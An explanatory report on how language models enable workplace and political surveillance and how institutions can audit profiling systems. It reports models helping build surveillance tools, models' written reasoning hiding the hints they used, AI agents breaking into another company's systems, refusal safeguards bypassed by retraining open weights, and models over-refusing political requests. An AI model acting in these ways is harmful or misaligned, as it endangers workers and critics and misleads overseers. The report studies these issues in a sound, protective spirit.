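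The labor law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the GDPR and the AI Act are not enough, because software can comply with privacy law and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. Employers' groups generally say the two laws are enough. Aloisi and De Stefano want a ban in every sector on monitoring union activity, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. In response to fears about lost productivity, they cite an experiment in three German firms in which consulting with workers improved their jobs without reducing the gains from new technology, but three firms are too few to show that this would usually happen.

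The European Trade Union Confederation also wants binding law. It called the Commission's plans "not ambitious enough" in a statement republished by industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions.

The Commission hoped to adopt its proposal in early December 2026, according to Aloisi and De Stefano. Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it. The Platform Work Directive took almost three years from proposal to adoption, and governments had another two years to put it into national law.

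## What changes when language models do the reading?

Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make it easy to read everything a workforce or a group of critics writes and to guess at what they left unsaid. A keyword filter like the one in Amazon's planned chat app catches only the words on its list. With "union" on the list, it would flag a message about a credit union but miss "come to Dana's on Thursday and bring your pay slip". Earlier classifiers could learn to catch the second message, but someone first had to collect and label many similar ones. A language model needs only an instruction in plain English, such as "list employees who seem unhappy with management and explain why".

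The proxies in the earlier examples were things an employer had recorded, such as shared breaks. A language model can use the wording of any message as a proxy. It can also link accounts that belong to the same person and write a plausible reason for each flag.

### Inferring politics from ordinary posts

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues showed that language models could work out facts such as a writer's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy and language models.

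Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats. They took 3,511 Debate.org users who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in a conservative or a Democratic forum. For each Reddit user, they collected up to 100 recent comments from across the site. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, then guessed each writer's party and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

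The researchers scored the guesses with macro F1, a measure that combines the share of each party's members a model finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here, and a perfect model would score 1.

| What GPT-4o used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| A single text | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| A person's texts on general topics | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| A person's texts on politics | 0.75 | 0.83 |

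For the second and third rows, the researchers kept only the texts the model was most confident about. On Reddit, general conversation revealed a person's party almost as well as political argument did. Texts about religion, economics and health were more revealing than those about sports or music, and GPT-4o used cues such as mentions of Taylor Swift and Tesla. It still predicted party well after the researchers removed posts that might have been openly political.

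On single texts, GPT-4o was only slightly better than the best older classifiers, which scored 0.61 and 0.58. The larger change is that GPT-4o needed no training examples. It scored above 0.8 on the texts where it rated its confidence highest and close to chance where it rated its confidence lowest, so an employer that acted on every guess would often be wrong.

The test was easier than real profiling in some ways, because the users were split evenly between the two parties and people who are popular in a party forum are probably more partisan than most. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may do better. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether models can detect support for a union. Messages about shifts and pay might reveal union support more directly than a comment about Tesla reveals a vote, but people are more careful about what they write at work.

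### Naming the author of an anonymous post

Workers and whistleblowers often post under false names, which has protected them mainly because identifying them took a lot of effort. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of that protection remains. The researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the result to a language model that could search the web. The model correctly identified 226 users (67%) and misidentified 25. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

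Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these users were easier to find than most, because people who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide. Results on harder tasks varied widely. When the researchers required 99% of matches to be right, a staged version of their method linked 45% of Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. But it matched only 2.8% of accounts belonging to the same person in different Reddit film communities.

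An employer has an advantage that these researchers lacked, because a smaller pool of possible authors makes matching easier. If someone anonymously describes unsafe staffing at a clinic, the clinic may have 300 people to consider, and it already holds years of their emails. But the author might be a patient or a former employee, and software that always names a current staff member would then accuse the wrong person.

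### The cost of reading everything

A rough estimate shows how little money now stands in the way. Take an employer with 50,000 staff who each write 40 emails and chat messages a day, averaging 75 words. Models charge by the token, a word or part of a word, and 75 words come to about 100 tokens. Anthropic launched its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. If the employer submits each person's messages once a day with 1,000 tokens of instructions, and gets back a score and a short reason, the daily cost is:

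reading: 50,000 × (40 × 100 + 1,000) = 250 million tokens, or $250

writing: 50,000 × 100 = 5 million tokens, or $25

That is $275 a day, or about $69,000 for a year of 250 working days, which is roughly $1.40 per employee. A model ten times as expensive would still cost only $14 per employee. People reading at 250 words a minute would need 10,000 hours to read one day's messages, which is a full day's work for 1,250 readers.

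If the model flags 1% of staff each day, or 500 people, and an analyst spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, the employer needs about 16 full-time analysts. At $50 an hour, they would cost $6,250 a day, more than 20 times as much as the model's reading. The employer therefore has a strong financial incentive to skip human review.

### Misreadings and invented reasons

Some errors are particularly likely to affect people who criticize or organize. If a nurse wrote "another pizza party instead of a raise, I feel so valued," a current model would probably notice the sarcasm. It would have more trouble with a joke that depends on something that happened on the ward last week. A search for language hostile to the president, like the one appointees reportedly described to managers at the Environmental Protection Agency, would have the same difficulty with sarcastic remarks about politics.

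Quoted speech causes a different error. If a payroll clerk forwards a union leaflet to ask whether its wage figures are correct, software that reads the clerk's messages as one block could attribute the leaflet's words to the clerk.

Dialect can also affect how a model judges a writer. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) compared language models' responses to texts in African American English and standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. The study used older models and did not examine workplace monitoring, but a model that rates employees' messages for anger or disloyalty could make similar mistakes.

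Managers may also trust a flag more when it comes with a clear explanation, even if that explanation doesn't reflect how the model reached its result. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time on average. A model might similarly lower a packer's score because the packer complained about overtime, then attribute the score to "declining engagement".

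These explanations could change the legal position of the grocery picker from the earlier example, who would lose her claim because her supervisor saw only a total. If the supervisor had also seen an explanation that she "appears to be gathering support for a pay demand", she could show that the company knew about her organizing. But the employer could instruct the model never to mention organizing in its reasons, which would remove this evidence and might leave the scores unchanged.

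### What developers' policies forbid

Most employers and agencies get these models from a few companies, whose usage policies forbid some kinds of surveillance. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) followed on November 20. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter.

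| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring people | Bans tracking someone's communications, online activity or associations without consent | Bans monitoring or profiling people's private or sensitive information without authorization | Bans tracking or monitoring people without consent |
| Inferring political views | Bans inferring them from biometric data | Bans inferring sensitive attributes | No specific rule |
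| Scoring people | Bans scores for trustworthiness or social behavior without notice or consent | Bans evaluating people by their social behavior or personal traits | No specific rule |
| Emotions at work | Bans inferring them, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans inferring them, except for medical or safety reasons | No specific rule |
| Decisions about workers | Requires review by a qualified person and notice that AI was involved | Requires human review of high-stakes actions | Requires human supervision if a decision could seriously harm someone's rights |
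| Police and security agencies | Bans many police uses, but may tailor its limits for some government customers | Requires approval and bans mass domestic surveillance | No specific rule |

Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also prohibits customers from using agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, to build profiles based on sensitive characteristics. Of the three main policies, only Anthropic's mentions trade union membership, and only in its rule on biometric data.

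For an ordinary employer, much depends on whether a form workers sign on their first day counts as consent. Anthropic's policy also generally allows aggregated analysis, which might cover a union-risk score for an entire store. OpenAI's ban on evaluating people by their traits has no exception for consent. Taken literally, the ban would rule out most of the individual scores described so far. But OpenAI also allows employment decisions with human review, so it is unclear where the company draws the line.

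Workers can't enforce these policies, because the policies are terms between a developer and its customers. Developers sometimes enforce them. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts, apparently from China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights protests on social media. But a developer that sees only a batch of emails and a request for "engagement scores" has little way of knowing that the customer plans to use the scores against organizers.

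### Whether the models refuse

A model can also refuse a request, but *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave substantial help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests (60%) in tests between March and May 2026. In response to a request for a product that would secretly profile employees, ChatGPT designed one that estimated how likely each person was to resign, whether they agreed with management, and their "likelihood of raising formal complaints". It added a reminder about privacy law. In response to one of a separate set of 55 disguised requests, it wrote a working program to scan a company's network for talk of unionizing and alert managers.

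Hussain ran each request in a fresh session without logging in, and reviewed every answer by hand. The researchers chose the requests to cover many kinds of system, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. Some requests were close to ordinary engineering questions, such as how to process video from 500 cameras.

In March 2026, Hall got a very different result from Hussain's in *The Dictatorship Eval*, which tested five models on 138 scenarios, including requests to build a mass surveillance system or to use customer data to find and target a company's critics. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all the direct requests, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half and China's DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Hall's requests were more openly authoritarian than many of Hussain's, which probably explains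 much of the difference. Hall and Hussain also tested different versions of OpenAI's models, and Hall relied on language models to score the answers.

Almost all this resistance disappeared when Hall asked for a routine change to software that already had an obviously repressive purpose. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, added record-keeping to a program that gave worse answers to users it had identified as critics of the company. This is a serious weakness, because a programmer who maintains a monitoring system will usually ask for a bug fix without describing the system's purpose.

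Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, later reported that Anthropic had begun using these scenarios to train and evaluate its models, and that Claude Opus 4.8 did better on them. Training on a published test can improve the score more than the behavior, so Hall wants future scenarios kept secret. Anthropic also runs its own tests with longer conversations about tracking and surveillance. In those tests, it found that Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as an earlier model overall but raised concerns about a user's purpose sooner.

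### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most important conflict over a developer's limits began with two clauses in Anthropic's government contracts. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". These limits had already caused friction. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* reported that Anthropic's surveillance rules had fewer exceptions than its competitors'. OpenAI's policy at the time restricted "unauthorized monitoring", which might have allowed any legal monitoring.

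In January 2026 Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court ruling. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on February 26. The following week Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

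Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which ruled against it 2–1 on September 25. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026) describes the government's main point as the right not to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November that the majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a risk. A commander might reasonably worry about software that could refuse an order during an operation.

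On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Anthropic also said that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. It warned that other firms now risked punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

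The full court may well rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on November 20 that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Either way, the case is about whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, so it won't settle whether the government may use AI to monitor Americans on a large scale.

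### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. The accusation reflects a serious argument about democracy, which is that voters can remove a government and courts can overrule it, but neither can do much about a company's usage policy. Anthropic decides what "mass surveillance" means in its policy and can change the policy whenever it likes. Hall adds that a model usually can't see enough context to tell repression from ordinary administration. A request to sort complaints about a mayor might come from an official who wants to fix potholes or from one who wants to know who complained.

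An "any lawful use" rule permits much surveillance that is lawful only in the sense that no court has ruled on it, often because nobody has had standing to sue. Mass surveillance also used to require many people. An agency that needed 1,250 readers had to worry that some would object or talk to a journalist, but it doesn't have that worry with a model that never refuses.

Anthropic's limits on the use of its product were less of a veto than Hegseth suggested, because the Pentagon is free to choose a supplier without such limits or build its own system. Anthropic's complaint is stronger where the government not only switches suppliers but also penalizes a company for its position. But a company's refusal is a fragile protection, since it may last only until the next contract negotiation or change of management.

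Models' refusals can also harm the people they are meant to protect. *An Export We Don't Want*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, compared how models handled requests for politically critical material about ten countries. Models refused 34% of requests about countries that punish criticism of the authorities and 14% of requests about the others. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse the same political request when it concerned China. They were especially likely to refuse to help people act together, even in peaceful support of the government. A model trained to be cautious about politics might therefore refuse to help a protester with a leaflet but still help the police fix their software.

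### Models that anyone can run

Developers can enforce limits only on models they control. Some companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer can't see how people use these copies or suspend their access. Llama-3.1-8B, the smaller model that Lee and colleagues tested, is open-weight. It generally matched or beat the best older classifiers at guessing people's politics, though on single Reddit texts it scored only 0.53, barely above chance.

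Much stronger open-weight models now exist, and the best are only months behind the leading commercial ones. Before releasing a model, developers can train it to refuse certain requests, and Liu and colleagues note that every copy keeps the restrictions stored in its weights. But the models that refused most in their tests weren't the ones whose restrictions were hardest to bypass, and a user with the weights can retrain the model. An employer can therefore score its staff's emails for signs of organizing without any AI company's permission. Laws on what employers may do with data still apply, whichever model the employer uses.

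## How can an institution test and limit such a system?

An institution can limit a profiling system by deciding whether the purpose justifies profiling anyone and, if so, which records to combine, what outcome to predict, who sees the scores and what they may do with them. It can test the system by running it on invented records, asking people who understand organizing to review the inputs, and comparing flags at sites with and without a union campaign. Comparing organizers' scores with everyone else's would be the most direct test, but it seems to require a list of organizers, which an employer shouldn't have.

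### Decisions to make before scoring anyone

Suppose the hospital chain whose insider-risk tool flagged the billing clerk decides to redesign it. The chain wants to stop people from stealing patient records in bulk, and it may not need to profile anyone to do that. It could cap downloads at 200 records a day and require a colleague's approval for more. It would then not have to monitor the whole staff's moods and habits to catch a few thieves. But a careful thief could still take up to 200 records a day, and honest auditors would sometimes have to wait for approval. If the tool's real purpose is to find out who might organize, adding safeguards later can't fix it. Frerick and colleagues want states to ban or limit harmful automated systems and to restrict what employers collect in the first place.

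If the chain still wants a score, it has to choose which data sources to combine. Leaving out complaints and the wording of messages would have lowered the clerk's score from 75 to 50, below the threshold of 70. This keeps a protected complaint from counting against the person who made it, but it also removes a clue about the rare employee who complains and then takes revenge.

An experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives a rough idea of how much accuracy a model can lose when data is left out. Their models predicted how people would perform in simulated job and loan tasks. The models were right about 92% of the time with gender and nationality among the inputs, and 84.5% of the time without them. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 70% of the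 time, so dropping the two inputs lost about a third of the models' improvement over that guess. The data came from only 528 people, and a security tool that ignores complaints might lose more or less accuracy.

The target variable determines whose opinions the model learns. The chain might have 900 write-ups for "misconduct" but only 12 confirmed data thefts. Predicting confirmed theft would avoid copying supervisors' dislike of people who complain, but 12 cases are too few to train a reliable model, and they include only the thieves who got caught. The chain might do better with a written rule that staff could read and object to, such as checking anyone who copies thousands of files in their last two weeks at work.

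Restricting who sees the score makes it harder for a supervisor to search for a pretext to punish an organizer. The chain could limit access to a few analysts outside the clerk's line of management and log every search they make. Their checks would take longer, though, and without the supervisor they wouldn't know that the clerk was covering for a sick colleague.

What a flag is allowed to trigger matters most to people flagged by mistake, who made up nearly all of those flagged in the earlier insider-risk example. A mistake does limited harm if the flag can lead only to a confidential check and never reaches the scheduling and promotion systems. However, a real thief may get another day to copy files. A temporary block on bulk copying, which ends after 24 hours unless an analyst renews it, would reduce that risk.

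### Invented records

A tester can put invented records that differ only in protected activity through the system and check whether the results differ. Researchers have long used this method, called a correspondence experiment, to study hiring by people. Nüß (*Management Opposition, Strikes and Union Threat*, 2025) sent 13,000 fictitious applications to German employers, some of which revealed union membership or support. Union members got 15% fewer callbacks on average, and the gap was widest at large firms and in sectors with many union members.

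*Blacklist or Short List* (2022), the first U.S. study to compare callbacks for union supporters and other applicants, found no difference for entry-level jobs that don't require a college degree. The paper suggests that U.S. unions have become so weak that employers may no longer bother to screen for their supporters. An employer therefore can't assume that a result from another country or kind of job applies to its own system.

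In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the same approach on language models that rated applicants for teaching jobs, and found moderate differences by race and gender. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes AI agents that write test résumés differing in one demographic trait but listing the same qualifications.

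Testing a workplace system is harder than changing a line on a résumé because organizing is a pattern of behavior. The tester needs at least three versions of the same worker: one who messages 8 colleagues a week, one who messages 26 about a football tournament, and one who messages 26 about a pay petition. Suppose their risk scores are 31, 58 and 58. The subject of the messages evidently doesn't affect the score, but the organizer still scores 27 points more than the quiet worker because the software counts wide contact as a risk. A tester who compared only the football fan with the organizer would have missed this. If the scores were 31, 40 and 58, the software would be penalizing both the contact and its subject.

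The invented workers also have to resemble real ones. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing online platforms, shows that auditors who don't know how a platform's real data are distributed get a biased estimate of how its model behaves. An employer can reduce this problem by starting with records of real working weeks, removing the names, and changing only the relevant details.

Results can also go out of date quickly. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on 24,024 pairs of applications each. The only model from 2023 favored applicants with names associated with white people by 2.12 percentage points, but the bias reversed in later generations. An employer should therefore repeat its tests whenever a vendor changes the underlying model.

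Paired records can also help reviewers decide where to look. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) ranked hiring decisions by the size of the measured bias in each. Reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random 5%. In a workplace, reviewers could start with the flags that would disappear if the software ignored a worker's complaint or contacts. This method misses any kind of bias that the audit doesn't measure.

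### People who recognize the signs

Engineers may not realize that an input tracks organizing or whistleblowing. A former organizer would probably notice that "breaks shared with the same co-workers" describes how a campaign starts, and a lawyer for whistleblowers would probably notice that "prints documents after 6 p.m." describes many clients. An employer can ask a small group of such people to review each input and identify who, besides the intended targets, would match it.

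This review costs little and doesn't require anyone's personal data. It works well for a tool with thirty inputs, but nobody can usefully read the thousands that a large model might use, or guess how they combine. For a large model, the group could instead look for what the highest-scoring invented workers have in common. The group should include someone from security, because an organizer may not know why a signal matters.

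### Flags before and after a campaign

An employer can also check whether flags rise when a campaign begins. In an invented example, the share of workers flagged at a site with a campaign rises from 4% to 9%. At a similar site without one, it rises from 4% to 5%, perhaps because the vendor updated the software. Subtracting the second change from the first removes whatever affected both sites equally:

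excess = (9% − 4%) − (5% − 4%) = 4 percentage points

Chance alone could produce some of this excess. If the four percentages come from independent samples of *n* workers each, the standard error, which measures how much the excess would typically vary by chance, is:

standard error = √[(0.04 × 0.96 + 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / *n*]

| Workers at each site | Excess | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
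|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 points | about 2 points | 0 to 8 points |
| 2,000 | 4 points | about 1 point | 2 to 6 points |

With 500 workers at each site, the result is borderline because the range extends almost exactly to zero, but with 2,000 at each site, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The samples are rarely independent. Many of the same people work at a site before and after the campaign starts, which usually makes the true standard error smaller. But one incident, such as a broken time clock, can get a whole shift flagged at once, which makes it larger. With only two sites, the employer can't separate the campaign's effect from the effect of anything else that changed at one of them, such as a strict new manager. The employer should use several comparison sites and choose them before looking at the results.

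The starting date matters too, because organizers often work quietly for months before they file a petition. If the employer counts those months as "before the campaign", the baseline may already include extra flags, which would make the increase look too small.

A reassuring result from a small site means little. Suppose 50 of the site's 500 workers are organizing and the software starts flagging ten of them, or one in five. The site's rate rises by only 2 points, about one standard error, so the employer would probably attribute the rise to chance. A clear excess doesn't prove that the flags fell on organizers, but it is a good reason to examine the flags, and the employer can calculate it without knowing who is organizing.

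### Testing without giving the employer a list

Using names makes the test much more powerful. Suppose that 60 of 500 workers are organizing, and the software has flagged 18 of them (30%) and 22 of the other 440 (5%). The 25-point gap has a standard error of about 6 points, so the result is clear even at a site this small.

But even a well-meaning employer that compiled such a list would have something like the construction companies' card index. The list could leak, or a new manager could use it to decide whom to dismiss. Employers' lawyers may also object, because the list could help a dismissed worker prove that the employer knew about the organizing.

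Government agencies have the same problem with ethnicity. The Dutch agency that pays student grants chose students for fraud checks partly by their age, their type of education and how far they lived from their parents. None of these inputs records ethnicity, so finding out whether the checks fell more heavily on some ethnic groups required ethnicity data from another source.

There are several ways to run a test without giving the employer the names:

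| Remedy | Who knows the names | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outside auditor holds the list | The auditor | Workers have to trust the auditor, whom the employer may be paying |
| The union holds the list | The union | It may omit people who organize without joining |
| Synthetic records | Nobody | Invented organizers may not behave like real ones |
| Aggregate comparison of sites | Nobody | It can miss harm to a small group |

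Where workers have a union or an organizing committee, a combination of the first two is probably best. The union and the employer would each replace workers' names with codes, using a secret key from a neutral auditor. The employer could use that key to decode any list it later obtains, so the auditor must never return the matched codes. The auditor would report only totals, such as 18 of 60 and 22 of 440. It should not report on very small groups, because "three of three organizers flagged" identifies all three.

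Employers may prefer to give auditors individual records that have been blurred or stripped of detail. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting health coverage, and found that this can greatly increase errors, even in a simple comparison between groups. Totals can be easier to protect. The paper notes that adding a little random noise, a method known as differential privacy, works well for simple counts. For example, reporting 19 flagged organizers instead of 18 would not change the auditor's conclusion.

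How much access an auditor needs depends on whether the employer is honest. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained software to audit small models under different conditions. More data and computing power helped more than access to a model's inner workings when the software was estimating the gap between two groups. But that access was decisive for detecting a company that passed off the model's answer to one query as its answer to another. These were simple models, so the exact results may not carry over to a large employer's system. Still, an auditor who suspects an employer of supplying false scores should ask to inspect the profiling software itself.

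Employers can also weaken an audit by limiting its scope. Goyal and colleagues describe an outside investigation at OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another company's systems. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report.

To test whether a system penalizes whistleblowers, an employer has to rely mainly on synthetic records and on reviewers who know how people prepare disclosures. Unions cannot supply a list of whistleblowers, and an employee who is still gathering evidence may have told nobody.

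### What EU law allows testers to do

The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* now lets companies use sensitive data, including trade union membership and political opinions, to test for bias, but only if the test is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, wouldn't work. Companies must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias, if not earlier.

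The permission originally covered only companies that supply high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, extended it to users of those systems, on the grounds that users can cause bias too. An employer can therefore test a system it bought from a vendor. National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that any extension stay clearly limited and have strong safeguards.

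The ban on access by other parties keeps workers' union membership from being passed around, but it may also stop an employer from sending such data to an outside auditor. Leaving the names with the union could avoid part of this problem, although the union would generally need its members' consent to share them, even in coded form. A larger weakness is that the permission doesn't require anyone to test, so an employer that prefers not to know whether its software penalizes union members can choose not to check.

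### Whether human review catches the mistakes

Many laws and company policies rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, but evidence that this works is mixed. Gaudeul and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some worked alone, and others had advice from either a model that ignored gender and nationality or one that favored men and Germans. The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favor women, while those advised by the discriminatory model tended to favor men.

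Even when the software clearly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, so they weren't simply following it. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* describes an experiment in which participants followed the AI much more often, so the rate seems to vary a lot with the task. But even the weaker influence changed which group the professionals favored.

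In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. This is worrying for organizers because a reviewer who knows that management opposes a union has little reason to clear a worker who supports it.

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) reports more encouraging results from 58,765 searches for job candidates on Denmark's largest job portal. Recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions and then did their own search produced lists that were fairer to women and men than lists from the software alone or from recruiters who ignored it. Recruiters chose when to look at the suggestions, so the jobs for which they did so may have differed in other ways from the rest. The portal also hid candidates' names,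 photographs and gender, which might explain part of the result.

A reviewer of workplace flags could examine the case before seeing the score, with any mention of complaints or unions hidden. But this takes time, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that case-by-case review turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study in which people were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations, so reviewers may also miss the flags that most need correcting.

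Evidence from the courts doesn't settle whether human review can limit such a system. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithmic advice to judges, reports that judges often override the advice, but it also describes an analysis of 22 studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias. TechDispatch (2025), a guide to human oversight, says it is wrong to assume that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it or have suitable intentions.

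An employer can test its reviewers by adding invented cases to their queue. Suppose the reviewers receive 40 flags for people organizing a football tournament and 40 for people organizing a union, with otherwise identical records. If they clear 38 of the first group and 22 of the second, they are adding a bias of their own. The reviewers would need to know that such tests occur, but not which cases are invented.

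### Notice and union contracts

Unions can negotiate limits on monitoring, but few members report having strong ones. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) describes a survey of 1,634 US union members in January and February 2025. About 38% said their contract had at least one provision on automated management or surveillance, while 42% didn't know. The most common provision was advance notice (23%), followed by an explanation of how the employer would use the data (18%).

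Only 12% reported a right to correct the data, and access to the data was the least common provision, according to the report's summary. Most members with any protection reported just one or two provisions. The true figures could be higher or lower, because the survey measured what members believed rather than what their contracts said.

Such a provision appeared in 51% of contracts from 2021 or earlier and 36% of those from 2024 or 2025. Unions that had prepared to strike or invited members to bargaining sessions were about 7 percentage points more likely to have one. The industries where workers report the most monitoring were generally not those where union members report the most protection. Workers who are still trying to form a union have no contract that could include such a provision.

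Notice might help people understand a system, but the evidence is only a correlation. Union members who reported a notice provision were more likely to say they understood how tracking affected their jobs and had a say over technology. The notice may have informed them, or active unions may both win such provisions and keep their members informed. About a quarter of all members said they understood the tracking but had no meaningful say in how their employer used technology.

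Notice can also frighten people, as the experiments with reminders of surveillance suggest. A letter with the words "we analyze your messages for risk" might discourage workers from talking to each other more than a secret score would. A better notice would also list what the employer doesn't collect, what a score can't be used for and how to challenge one. That would help only if workers believed it, which is a good reason to put the limits in a contract that a union can enforce.

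### Separate reporting channels

A separate reporting channel lets people report wrongdoing without going through their supervisor. Some evidence suggests that such channels are useful. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found in 2020 that US companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in settlements. This might be because the companies fixed problems early, or because well-run companies encourage reports. The finding doesn't show that the people who reported problems were safe from profiling.

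A reporting channel has to be separate from the profiling data as well as from the supervisor. Whole Foods included calls to its tipline among the inputs to its union-risk map. An employer should keep reports, and the fact that someone made one, out of every system that scores staff. Insider-risk software would have to discard records of contact with the channel before calculating a score. Security staff will reasonably object that a thief could send stolen files to the channel's address. The employer could have the channel's own staff check unusually large files without telling the security team who sent them.

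An employer can test the separation between the reporting channel and the scoring software more easily than it can test most of the other safeguards. A tester creates two identical accounts, sends a report about false billing from one, and checks both scores the next day and again a month later, in case the data reach the software slowly. If the scores differ, information is leaking from the channel into the software.
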